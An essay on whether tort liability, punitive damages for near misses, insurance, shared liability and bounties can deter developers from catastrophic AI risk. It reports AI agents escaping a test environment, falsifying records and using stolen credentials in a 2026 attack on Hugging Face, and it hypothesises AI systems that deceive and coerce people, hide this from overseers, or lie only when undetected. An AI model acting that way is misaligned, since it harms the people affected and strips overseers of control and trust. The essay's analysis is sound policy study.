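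Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a disaster on that scale, but Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that treated the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If such a disaster is possible, the survivability requirement matters, because punishment can deter a mistake only if a defendant, a claimant and a court remain after it.

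### The argument in steps

The parts of this argument come from the economics of accidents, the study of risk and recent writing on AI, but no single author has set out the whole argument.

1. The threat of punishment makes people more careful only if they expect to be punished for a mistake.
2. To punish them, somebody has to bring a case, a court has to decide it and enforce the judgment, and the defendant must have something left to lose.
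3. Some mistakes with advanced AI could leave no claimant, no court or no defendant. Others could do far more damage than the defendant could pay for.
4. Developers therefore have nothing to fear from the law if they make a mistake that nobody survives. They also have no more damages to fear once the harm exceeds what they own.
5. Companies and lawmakers usually discover that a precaution or a penalty is too weak when it fails.
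6. Nobody can learn from a mistake that nobody survives.
7. Whatever makes developers careful about such mistakes must therefore work before they happen.

The claim that AI could do damage on this scale is the most open to dispute, because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A threat that nobody could carry out can still deter people, but only if they believe it, and any developer can see that no court would sit after human extinction.

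The argument covers three different failures, and some sanctions still work in two of them.

| What is missing after the harm | Example | What could still make the developer careful |
|---|---|---|
| Enough money to pay | A company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of harm | Fear of losing the company, or of prison |
| A claimant or a working court | A disaster brings down the government and its courts | Fear of a foreign court, or of one that survivors set up later |
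| Anybody to learn from the mistake | Human extinction | Rules enforced beforehand, or the developer's own wish to live |

### When the defendant cannot pay

A judgment-proof defendant cannot pay the damages it may owe, so it is indifferent to any liability beyond its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as though it would cost $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

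Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, which reduces the probability of an accident to p(x), and the accident would do harm L. Society is best off if the firm chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × L

But if the firm's assets, A, are smaller than L, a firm that cares only about the average outcome will minimise

x + p(x) × A

Because A is smaller than L, the firm gains less from each reduction in risk than society does, so it spends too little on precautions. Shavell showed that under strict liability a firm with very low assets will take no precautions, and that care rises as assets rise. Such a firm will also take up dangerous activities that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

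Damages multipliers help when a defendant might escape being sued, but not when it lacks the money to pay for the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain how the two problems differ in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. A firm that often escapes being sued pays too little for harms of every size, while a firm with only $1 billion underpays only for harms above that amount. Multiplying a $10 billion award by four gets nothing extra from the second firm, because the original award already takes everything it has.

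Because a firm can't pay more than it has, liability also gives it no reason to limit a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could install an emergency shutdown that would reduce a $10 trillion disaster to $5 trillion. The shutdown would save other people $5 trillion, but it would save the developer nothing because the developer would go bankrupt either way.

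Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add that firms that cannot pay are sometimes too careful. Money spent on precautions comes out of assets that the firm would lose in an accident anyway, so the victims bear part of the cost. This effect is small when bankruptcy is unlikely. If the chance of bankruptcy is 0.05%, a firm that spends $2 billion on a precaution passes only about $1 million of the cost on to victims.

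Small AI companies can be judgment-proof even for ordinary harms. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among AI legal services firms, many of which are young and have little money. An AI system that misses a filing deadline for one client may miss it for thousands, and the damages could easily exceed the firm's assets. Many of these firms also limit their liability in their contracts.

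A large developer can pay for much more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether the leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. A company with a market value of $1 trillion probably could. But market value reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and after a catastrophe they might expect very little. The company might then have only a few tens of billions of dollars to pay victims.

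Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance, safety regulation, and allowing only firms with enough assets to engage in a dangerous activity. He objected that the last of these excludes firms that could afford the average loss but not the worst one. A chemical plant might have a small chance of doing $2 million of damage, with an average loss of only $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 for the right to run the plant should perhaps be allowed to, even if it does not have $2 million. For a $10 trillion disaster, such a rule would exclude every company in the world.

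Courts could also make a parent company pay what its subsidiary owes, which helps only as far as the parent can pay. Prison is the only penalty on Shavell's list that does not depend on wealth, so it can still deter an executive whose company is already certain to fail.

### When no claimant or court remains

Weil calls harms "practically non-compensable" when nobody can sue over them or no defendant could pay for them. In the AXRP interview he names three: human extinction, a disruption so severe that the legal system stops working, and a disaster that costs more than the company and its insurers can pay. His example of the third is a disaster that kills a million people. US regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so a million deaths would come to about $10 trillion. Weil says that insurance policies tend to max out at about $10 billion, which at that rate would cover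 roughly a thousand deaths.

The collapse of the courts is a case between bankruptcy and extinction. People would survive and might want justice, but would have nowhere to bring a claim. Developers might still fear a foreign court, or one that survivors set up years later, but that fear is probably weak, because someone who expects a country to fall apart is unlikely to worry much about its future courts.

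Weil claims in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters that could not feasibly be compensated. If so, even a perfect system of ordinary damages would charge developers for only a small part of the risk they create.

Weil used this point against Anthropic in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, which the governor later vetoed. Anthropic had written to legislators asking for less enforcement before any harm occurred and more deterrence, with companies held responsible for actual catastrophes. Weil replied that nobody could hold a company responsible for extinction, a risk that Anthropic's chief executive had publicly warned about. Anthropic's approach makes sense for disasters that the company could pay for, and it could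 have argued that the bill needed to address only those, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the warning about extinction.

### When nobody is left to learn

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in "Searching for Safety" (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. He thought that if regulators demanded proof of safety before every trial, people would never gain the experience that makes later trials safer. Uber's testing followed this pattern when the company put a second person in each car after the crash in Tempe. An industry can learn from negligence lawsuits in the same way.

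In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between "endurable" disasters, from which people can recover, and "terminal" ones, which destroy or permanently cripple whoever they strike. Humanity has learned to handle epidemics, wars and industrial accidents by living through them. This method fails if a disaster is terminal for the whole species, he wrote, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and accept the cost of preventing it.

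Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because small mistakes are valuable when people can correct them, and Bostrom was writing about a mistake that nobody could correct. The practical question is whether people will be able to correct the mistakes AI produces.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, illustrates the point with engineering failures in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have corrected the mistake, and the engineers never regained contact.

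A society corrects its companies partly through courts, much as engineers corrected the lander through the antenna. Courts can deal with almost any accident except one that destroys the courts themselves.

Yudkowsky expects developers to reply that they can learn from weaker AI systems first. He doubts that the lessons will carry over, because a test that is safe enough to run differs from the real situation in the way that matters. Lending somebody ten dollars reveals little about whether you can trust him with a billion, since a clever thief would return the ten. NASA had ground tests and experience from earlier missions to draw on, but it lost the Mars Observer probe three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had built up during eleven months in space, under conditions that no test on Earth had fully reproduced.

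One commenter replied that this is a disagreement about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and that the essay does not settle it. That seems fair, since engineers do learn from tests, and most of the space probes that worked also faced conditions that nobody could copy exactly on the ground. But what developers learn before a catastrophe does not give anyone a second attempt after it.

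### A worked example

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion plans to release a new AI system that could cause one of three disasters. The law imposes strict liability, investigators always trace the harm, and courts award full damages whenever they can. One of the disasters, extinction, would kill 8 billion people. At $10 million per death, the damages would total $80,000 trillion.

| Disaster | Chance | Harm | Average harm | Most the firm could pay | Expected liability |
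|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accident | 1% | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Human extinction | 0.01% | $80,000 trillion | $8 trillion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | | | About $8 trillion | | $1.1 billion |

The firm could spend $2 billion on a precaution that halves all three risks. This would save society about $4 trillion on average, two thousand times its cost. But it would reduce the firm's expected liability by only $0.55 billion, so a firm that worried only about lawsuits would not buy it.

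Negligence liability gives the firm a stronger incentive, as Shavell observed, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Buying the precaution would then save the full $1.1 billion, which still wouldn't justify spending $2 billion but would justify spending $1 billion.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan warn that this advantage may disappear in practice. A careless firm can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. In this example, the precaution would prevent only half of the accidents. If the firm could always show which accidents the precaution would not have prevented, buying it would again save the firm $0.55 billion.

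Punishment can still deter ordinary harms. If one of the three disasters happens, there is a 90% chance that it will be the $10 billion accident, which the firm can pay for in full. Halving the risk of that accident alone would save the firm $50 million on average, so the firm would buy a $40 million precaution that did this. Liability would work properly for nine disasters out of ten, but the remaining one would account for nearly all of the average harm. Even if lawsuits have worked well for ordinary accidents, that is therefore little reassurance about the worst ones.

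### What changes if the guesses are wrong

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The table below shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the decision about the $2 billion precaution.

| Change to the example | Average saving to society | Saving to the firm | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,005 billion | $0.55 billion | No |
| Extinction is impossible | $5 billion | $0.55 billion | No |
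| The chance of extinction is one in a million | $45 billion | $0.55 billion | No |
| The two disasters with survivors are four times as likely | $4,020 billion | $2.2 billion | Yes |
| The firm is worth $10 trillion | $4,005 billion | $5.05 billion | Yes |
| The precaution reduces only the risk of extinction | $4,000 billion | Nothing | No |

The firm in this example would make the same decision even if extinction were impossible. The precaution's benefit to society would still be more than twice its cost, but the firm would still refuse to buy it because it could pay for only a tenth of the $10 trillion catastrophe.

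Whether this precaution saves the firm more in liability than it costs depends on the guesses. A richer firm would buy it, and so would one that faced more frequent accidents. But the firm would never be held liable for extinction, whether the chance of it is one in ten or one in a billion, and whether a life is valued at $1 million or $100 million. So a precaution that protects only against extinction will never reduce a firm's legal bills.

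Uncertainty about the probabilities is also no reason to treat the risk as zero. Bostrom points out that some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was impossible, but they had to decide what to do based on what they knew then.

### Developers would die too

Weil accepts that developers have reason to fear extinction even without the threat of court, since they would die with everybody else and their shareholders would lose everything. But Weil says this fear is not enough, because people care less about their own deaths than the law should make them care about the deaths of eight billion people.

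In the example, extinction would cost the owners their $1 trillion company. Suppose it would also kill 10,000 owners and employees whose lives the people in charge value at $10 million each, which adds $100 billion. Halving a 0.01% risk of losing all this is worth about $55 million. Together with the lower liability, the precaution would now save the firm roughly $0.6 billion, still far less than $2 billion. A chief executive who valued her own life at $10 million would pay $500 for the same reduction in her risk of death.

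Self-preservation becomes a stronger motive as the perceived risk rises. If the people in charge believed the chance of extinction was 0.3%, liability and fear for their company and their lives would together justify the precaution. At 10%, the precaution would be worth more than $50 billion to them. The objection is therefore strongest where developers believe the danger is high.

Many developers do not really believe in existential risk from AI. Weil gives the example of Yann LeCun, then at Meta. A developer who thinks extinction is impossible will not pay anything to avoid it. Liability does not correct this mistake, because its deterrent effect depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Weil would require developers to convince an insurer, who is likely to be more cautious.

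Fear of extinction deters a developer only if it believes that stopping would make it safer. Suppose five developers each create a 0.01% chance of extinction, for a total of about 0.05%. If one stops, the total falls to about 0.04%, unless the others take over its work. In that case, it has given up its business and is in almost as much danger as before. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may even believe that everyone is safer if it continues.

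Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls this way of thinking the "Anthropic Defense" and predicts in *Holly's basilisk* that it will sound feeble to people AI has injured. But fear of death will not stop a developer who sincerely believes it, even if it is a poor excuse. A rule that stopped all five developers at once would deal with the problem better than penalizing any one of them.

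Weil concedes that a developer might release a system that looks safe on all the available evidence but causes a catastrophe, and that neither liability nor most other policies would prevent this. The only remedies are to ban building such systems or to understand better how they work.

### If catastrophes come with warnings

A more hopeful objection is that smaller accidents would probably come before an AI catastrophe. If they do, courts can punish those responsible, and developers who try to avoid such accidents may also prevent the catastrophe.

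Ordinary damages could be enough if the smaller accidents were common. Suppose the chance of the $10 billion accident in the example were 30% instead of 1%. The firm's expected liability would rise to $4 billion. The precaution would halve that, saving the firm just enough to cover its $2 billion cost. By taking it, the firm would also halve the risk of extinction, which no court could punish.

This works only if the small accidents and the catastrophe have the same cause, so that one precaution reduces both risks. Better containment might be such a precaution. A test environment with no route to the internet would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it would also hinder an agent with a more dangerous aim.

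Other causes might produce no early accidents. The July agents were pursuing a better test score, and their activity was conspicuous enough for their victim to detect. Weil describes an AI system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Until then, such a system would behave well in every test and give courts nothing to punish. Yudkowsky has the same worry about the borrower who returns the ten dollars.

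Penalties for small accidents could hide the larger danger. If a developer pays damages each time its AI system is caught lying to a customer, it may train the system until the complaints stop. The system might have become honest, or it might have learned to lie only when nobody can tell. Weil said on the AXRP podcast that he worried that companies might remove the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

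Developers may find it hard to tell which dangers would be survivable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI that can match people at most tasks, argues that liability can still deter them because this uncertainty means they cannot safely ignore the worst outcomes when they decide whether to release a system.

This is a good reason to expect some overlap, because the precautions a firm takes to avoid lawsuits may protect against both kinds of failure. But the firm still has no reason to spend more than the survivable failures would cost it. If it came to believe that most failures would kill everyone, its expected liability would fall. The paper accepts that liability would not completely deter developers, since the winner of the race would still take the whole prize.

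Weil identifies a similar limit. He wants courts to charge developers extra for accidents that could easily have been much worse, but this can work only if such accidents occur. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he writes that if a catastrophe is unlikely to come with any warning, liability will give developers too little reason to prevent it.

### Severe disasters that people survive

The most likely AI catastrophe may be one that humanity would survive. An attack on power grids or a man-made epidemic could kill many thousands of people and still leave most courts working. All the publicly known accidents with escaped agents in 2026 were far smaller. If catastrophes that humanity would survive are the main danger, there will usually be a defendant, a claimant and a court, and the problem will mostly be that the defendant doesn't have enough money to pay for the harm.

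Elmore thinks the people responsible would then face criminal trials, whatever the law had said beforehand. She compares them to the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg, who objected that their conduct had not been a crime when they committed it. She argues that if AI companies had publicly warned about their own technology for years before a disaster that killed thousands, those warnings would look like evidence of recklessness.

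That may well happen, but the prospect is an unreliable deterrent. American executives could reasonably expect the constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws to protect them in American courts. An international tribunal would need governments willing to create it and hand over the defendants. People are also unlikely to change their plans because they might be tried after a disaster they do not expect, by a court that does not yet exist. Legislators who want the threat of punishment to deter people would have to define the offence in law now.

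Prison sentences could also restore the incentive to limit further harm, which disappears when a company can no longer pay for it. A developer worth $1 trillion loses the same amount whether its AI system does $2 trillion of harm or $10 trillion. If executives faced longer sentences for a larger disaster that they had recklessly failed to limit, they would have a personal reason to build an emergency shutdown and to use it even after the company was ruined.

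## Charging for catastrophic risk in advance: punitive damages, insurance and bounties

A court can't make a developer pay for a catastrophe that destroys the court or costs far more than the developer owns. Several proposals therefore collect the money while the developer can still pay, for example after a smaller accident or when it releases a system. Other proposals give insurers, rival developers or employees a financial reason to monitor the developer.

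### Punitive damages for near misses

A near miss is a limited harm whose cause could also have produced a catastrophe. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages after a near miss, so that the developer pays for the larger risk it took as well as for the harm it did.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

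Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one claimant. N is the average harm from all the catastrophes for which nobody could collect compensation. CP is the claimant's ordinary damages and CT is the total ordinary damages expected for all claimants, so CP ÷ CT is the claimant's share. Each patient in the drug trial has a 1% share, so each punitive award would be 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million.

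Weil's main condition is that precautions against the small harm must also reduce the risk of the large one, and EP and EA measure how far they do. If precautions that halve a claimant's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If the same precautions cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average across all claimants. Suppose the system in the drug trial also sent some patients the wrong bill. Better accounting software would fix the bills without making the system any more honest, so those patients would get almost no punitive damages.

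The July attack on Hugging Face would probably meet the condition, because better containment reduces both risks. But the punitive damages Weil proposes depend on somebody suing, and Hugging Face did not sue.

### What the formula does to a $1 trillion firm

Weil defines CT as the expected harm, but says that estimating it mostly means working out how much harm the system has actually done. The difference between expected and actual harm matters when near misses are rare. If the patients in the drug trial had only a one-in-ten chance of being harmed, a $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million on average. A court would have to award $20 billion to charge the developer the full $2 billion on average. This follows the same reasoning as Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier.

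The firm worth $1 trillion faced a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction. The firm could pay only $1 trillion after the catastrophe, leaving $9 trillion unpaid. At a 0.1% chance, that is an expected shortfall of $9 billion. To recover it through the $10 billion accident, which has a 1% chance, a court would have to add $900 billion in punitive damages. The firm could just afford this. Leaving out extinction for now, its expected liability would equal the expected harm, $10.1 billion, so Weil's proposal would work perfectly.

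Once extinction is included, N rises to about $8 trillion, and the award after an accident should be about $800 trillion. The firm has only $1 trillion, so any accident would take all its assets. Its expected liability would rise from $1.1 billion under ordinary damages to $11 billion. The precaution that halves all three risks would save the firm $5.5 billion, so the firm would now pay $2 billion for it. It would still refuse to pay $10 billion, although society would gain about $4 trillion.

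| What the precaution does | Average saving to society | Saving to the firm under ordinary damages | Saving to the firm with damages for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves all three risks | $4,005 billion | $0.55 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Halves only the risk of extinction | $4,000 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Prevents only the $10 billion accident | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |

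Weil says his formula would reward a developer for reducing the risk of catastrophe even if small accidents stayed just as common. That is true only while the developer can afford the award. Halving the risk of extinction should cut the award from $800 trillion to $400 trillion, but a firm with $1 trillion would go bankrupt either way.

### Removing the warnings

In the bottom row of the table, the firm would spend up to $10 billion to prevent an accident that costs society $100 million on average. The catastrophe and extinction would remain just as likely, and nobody would get a warning. Weil acknowledges that a developer could avoid punitive damages by eliminating every harm that somebody could sue over.

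The elasticity terms, EP and EA, are supposed to prevent this, but they only determine each claimant's share of the total. Suppose every precaution against small accidents does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. EP and EA are then both low, but their ratio is still about 1, so the developer still owes all of N. It therefore has a strong incentive to remove the warnings in the case where removing them does the least good. A court could multiply by EP alone, but the developer would then pay for only part of the risk.

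Weil told AXRP that his system might work without any developer ever paying, because developers only need to expect that they would pay if a near miss happened. He also thinks a dangerous system is unlikely to give no warning, because a slightly different version of it would probably give some. Both points hold only if developers don't know in advance which versions will fail in public.

### Obstacles in American courts

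Weil concedes that claimants could rarely prove the malice or recklessness that US law requires for punitive damages. The Supreme Court also limits the size of punitive damages under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the ratio in the drug trial is 200 to 1.

A better precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have harmed its intended victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and nearly everybody an AI catastrophe might have killed would be outside it.

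Weil doesn't expect judges to adopt his proposal. He points out that they have not followed Polinsky and Shavell, whom he considers much more prestigious than himself. A state legislature could instead drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. A clear statute would give companies fair warning, which might answer some of the Supreme Court's concerns.

Giving $20 million to someone with a $100,000 injury would also attract false claims. Weil suggests diverting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. The developer would pay the same amount, but claimants would have less reason to exaggerate.

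### Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed extra damages for near misses in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system that is improving itself suddenly becomes vastly more capable, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, so he wanted a policy that would help if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. He reasoned that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, such as an AI system that tries to deceive its owners and gets caught.

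Hanson would make the owner strictly liable for

D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages, H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that legislators choose. M is above zero, so even a very small harm can lead to a large award. N has a different meaning here from Weil's. It counts how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
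- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived somebody intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owner

Suppose that Hugging Face lost $5 million in July and that legislators had set M at $5 million and F at 3. The attack arguably meets four of the conditions, because general-purpose agents falsified records and used stolen credentials. On that count, OpenAI would owe $810 million. If a jury also found OpenAI's monitoring negligent, the total would rise to $2.43 billion. If escaping from the test environment also counted as fighting for control, the total would be $7.29 billion.

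Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil thinks it would limit them less than it appears to, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. A system might be partly self-improving, for example, and each disputed condition in the July case would triple the damages. Weil also sees no reason to weight all eight conditions equally. He would welcome a formula with numbers that juries could estimate easily, and says legislators could write one into law, but he doesn't think anybody knows enough yet to design it.

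Yudkowsky said he could see Hanson's rule actually helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

### The nuclear precedent

Hanson and Weil would both require developers to carry liability insurance. The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which helped to create an American nuclear industry when insurers would not cover reactors. After a serious accident, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so its liability is effectively strict. Its liability is also exclusive, so its insurance pays even if a supplier was at fault. In return, the Act caps total liability.

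Each reactor site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

A $16 billion cap like this would cut the $1 trillion firm's expected liability under ordinary damages from $1.1 billion to about $0.12 billion, greatly weakening its incentive to take precautions. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI partly for this reason. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can require precautions that the cap would otherwise discourage. No such rules exist yet for the most capable AI systems, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

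The nuclear insurers have still done more than pay claims. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and adjusts each plant's premium according to what the inspectors find. This is the part of the precedent that Cristian Trout wants to copy in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer.)

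### When insurance makes people safer

Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers reduce accidents by more than moral hazard increases them, and finds examples where they do and where they don't. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them were already safer than average, and became about 30% safer. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes led companies to pollute more, but insurance against severe pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, appears to have made them more careful.

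Insurers can also cut their losses without preventing any harm. According to research that Trout cites, cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients hide damaging information. He argues that strict liability gives insurers less opportunity to do this, so they have to prevent accidents to avoid paying for them.

Trout expects insurers to work hardest on safety when they cover a few large clients against enormous losses. An insurer with thousands of small policies can wait for accidents to happen and adjust its prices, but not if one accident might ruin it. Insurers that specialise in one industry also do better, especially mutuals, which their customers own. A single insurer keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for, because it has no competitors to copy the research and offer its customers a lower price.

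He therefore opposes a law that would make thousands of AI companies buy $100 million of general cover. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive would probably not challenge a chief executive who underestimated the risk.

Trout would instead make only the leading developers buy at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, including attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons. They could not use captives (insurers they own themselves), and their insurer would need a high financial strength rating. The government would encourage them to form a mutual, and could threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if they didn't.

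This would probably improve the advice that developers receive, but $2 billion is small compared with the damage from the catastrophes in question. If the $1 trillion firm bought such a policy, its insurer would expect to pay about $22 million under ordinary damages, since the combined chance of the accident and the catastrophe is 1.1%. Halving all the risks would save the insurer $11 million, so it would have no financial reason to insist on a $2 billion precaution. The insurer would also never pay a claim for extinction.

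Combining insurance with damages for near misses would give insurers more to lose. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI, strict liability for some harms and wider punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. But some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule or leave developers to pay these awards themselves.

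### What insurers cover now

Companies usually pay between 0.05% and 0.5% of the maximum payout for a year of cyber insurance. Trout's contacts in the industry suggested 6% to 10% for a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes, and he doubts that anybody would offer much more than $500 million voluntarily. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which a company worth $1 trillion could easily afford. A start-up could not afford that, so Trout suggests that any smaller developers the law covered could buy less cover.

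Insurers have been moving away from these risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several, including AIG, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Trout expects many insurers to exclude AI explicitly and then sell separate cover for it. Specialist policies already exist for ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information. Most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, although customers want more cover.

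If the law required developers to insure against a risk and no insurer would cover it, the developer would have to stop. *foom liability*, a commentary on Hanson's proposal, proposes requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. The commentator at first expected Hanson's rule to amount to a near-total ban on the most advanced AI, but came to prefer it to a pause because whoever had to pay would study the risks more carefully than politicians would.

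Weil thinks an insurer's refusal would often be the right result. In one version of his proposal, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and base the required cover on that estimate. The developer could release the system once it had persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough money to cover the risk.

### Paying people for the risk

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, has proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would immediately pay everyone whose life they put at risk. By contrast, an ordinary insurer could sell cover against extinction very cheaply, because nobody would be left to claim. Soares compares his scheme to an airline paying people when its aeroplanes fly over their house. Each flight has a tiny chance of crashing into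 the house, and in principle the airline could pay the people inside for accepting that chance.

At $10 million per life, a 0.01% chance of extinction would cost the developer $1,000 for each person on Earth, or $8 trillion in total. A one-in-a-million chance would cost $10 per person, or $80 billion, and a one-in-a-billion chance would cost one cent per person. The $1 trillion firm couldn't pay $8 trillion, so it would have to make its system safer or give it up.

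Charging in advance solves a problem that the other proposals can't, because the developer pays whether or not an accident ever happens. The developer would gain from hiding warnings only if doing so also misled whoever set the price. A precaution that reduced only the risk of extinction would directly reduce the charge.

But somebody would have to know the size of the risk before the system had failed. Weil told AXRP that if officials could measure the risk that precisely, they could just decide whether to allow the release. Some people would also refuse to accept a risk to their children's lives at any price, and accepting a payment they couldn't refuse would not be consent. Soares himself doubts that the world could organise such a scheme, and instead supports an internationally enforced halt to AI development.

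### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state funds that make insurers contribute when another insurer goes bankrupt. American reactor owners have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act.

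Suppose the $1 trillion firm has four rivals, each also worth $1 trillion. After the $10 trillion catastrophe, the five together could pay half the damages, instead of the tenth that the firm could pay alone. Each rival would face a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion through another firm's mistake, an average loss of $1 billion. The $2 billion precaution that halves the risk would save the four rivals a total of $2 billion and the firm $0.55 billion, so the rivals could offer to pay most of its cost and everyone would benefit.

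Friedman expects developers to respond by inspecting one another, agreeing on safety standards and sharing tools that make AI systems more reliable. At present, a developer that invents such a tool gains little by giving it away. The law would exempt these agreements from antitrust rules. Nuclear power provides some encouraging evidence. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactor owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though fear of public opinion and tougher regulation also motivated them.

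AI developers may be worse at this than reactor owners because they compete for the same customers, which electricity companies seldom do. A developer that lets a rival inspect its tests may give away the design of its next product. The rival might also demand unnecessary precautions to slow it down. And after an AI catastrophe, investors might value every AI company at much less, so the four rivals might have far less than $4 trillion when they had to pay.

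Moral hazard is a concern here too, since a reckless developer could leave part of the bill to its competitors. Friedman would normally make the developer spend everything it had before its competitors paid anything. He would make exceptions for a firm close to an important safety breakthrough, but many developers could claim to be. He also argues that fear of reckless rivals would give firms more reason to watch them.

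Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures are easy to check, but they measure a developer's size better than its carefulness. A firm with better containment would pay as much as a less careful firm of the same size. Friedman acknowledges that none of this works if courts rarely hold developers liable.

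### Fine-insured bounties

Bounties would help catch developers that hide what they are doing. Hanson argued in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* that police officers and other officials can protect one another by keeping silent. He would let anyone investigate and prosecute a crime, and would pay a bounty to whoever proved it. Offenders would pay fines, with insurance to cover them. According to *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, the fine should equal the harm done by one more such crime, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement.

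*The Goal*, on the website Extinction Bounties, proposes applying this to AI. Anyone who exposed a prohibited AI project would collect the fine. Employees would be well placed to report their own employers, because a large project needs many specialists and a great deal of equipment. An insurer that had to pay the fines would audit the developer closely and raise the premiums at any sign of danger.

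Hanson's rule gives impossibly large fines for extinction risk. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.2 billion people would call for a fine of about $82 billion, before dividing by the chance of detection. The site suggests a much smaller fine, such as $1 million, that bounty hunters could claim repeatedly. At $1 million per person per day, a project with a thousand staff would owe $1 billion a day. Few researchers would take such a job when they could easily find another.

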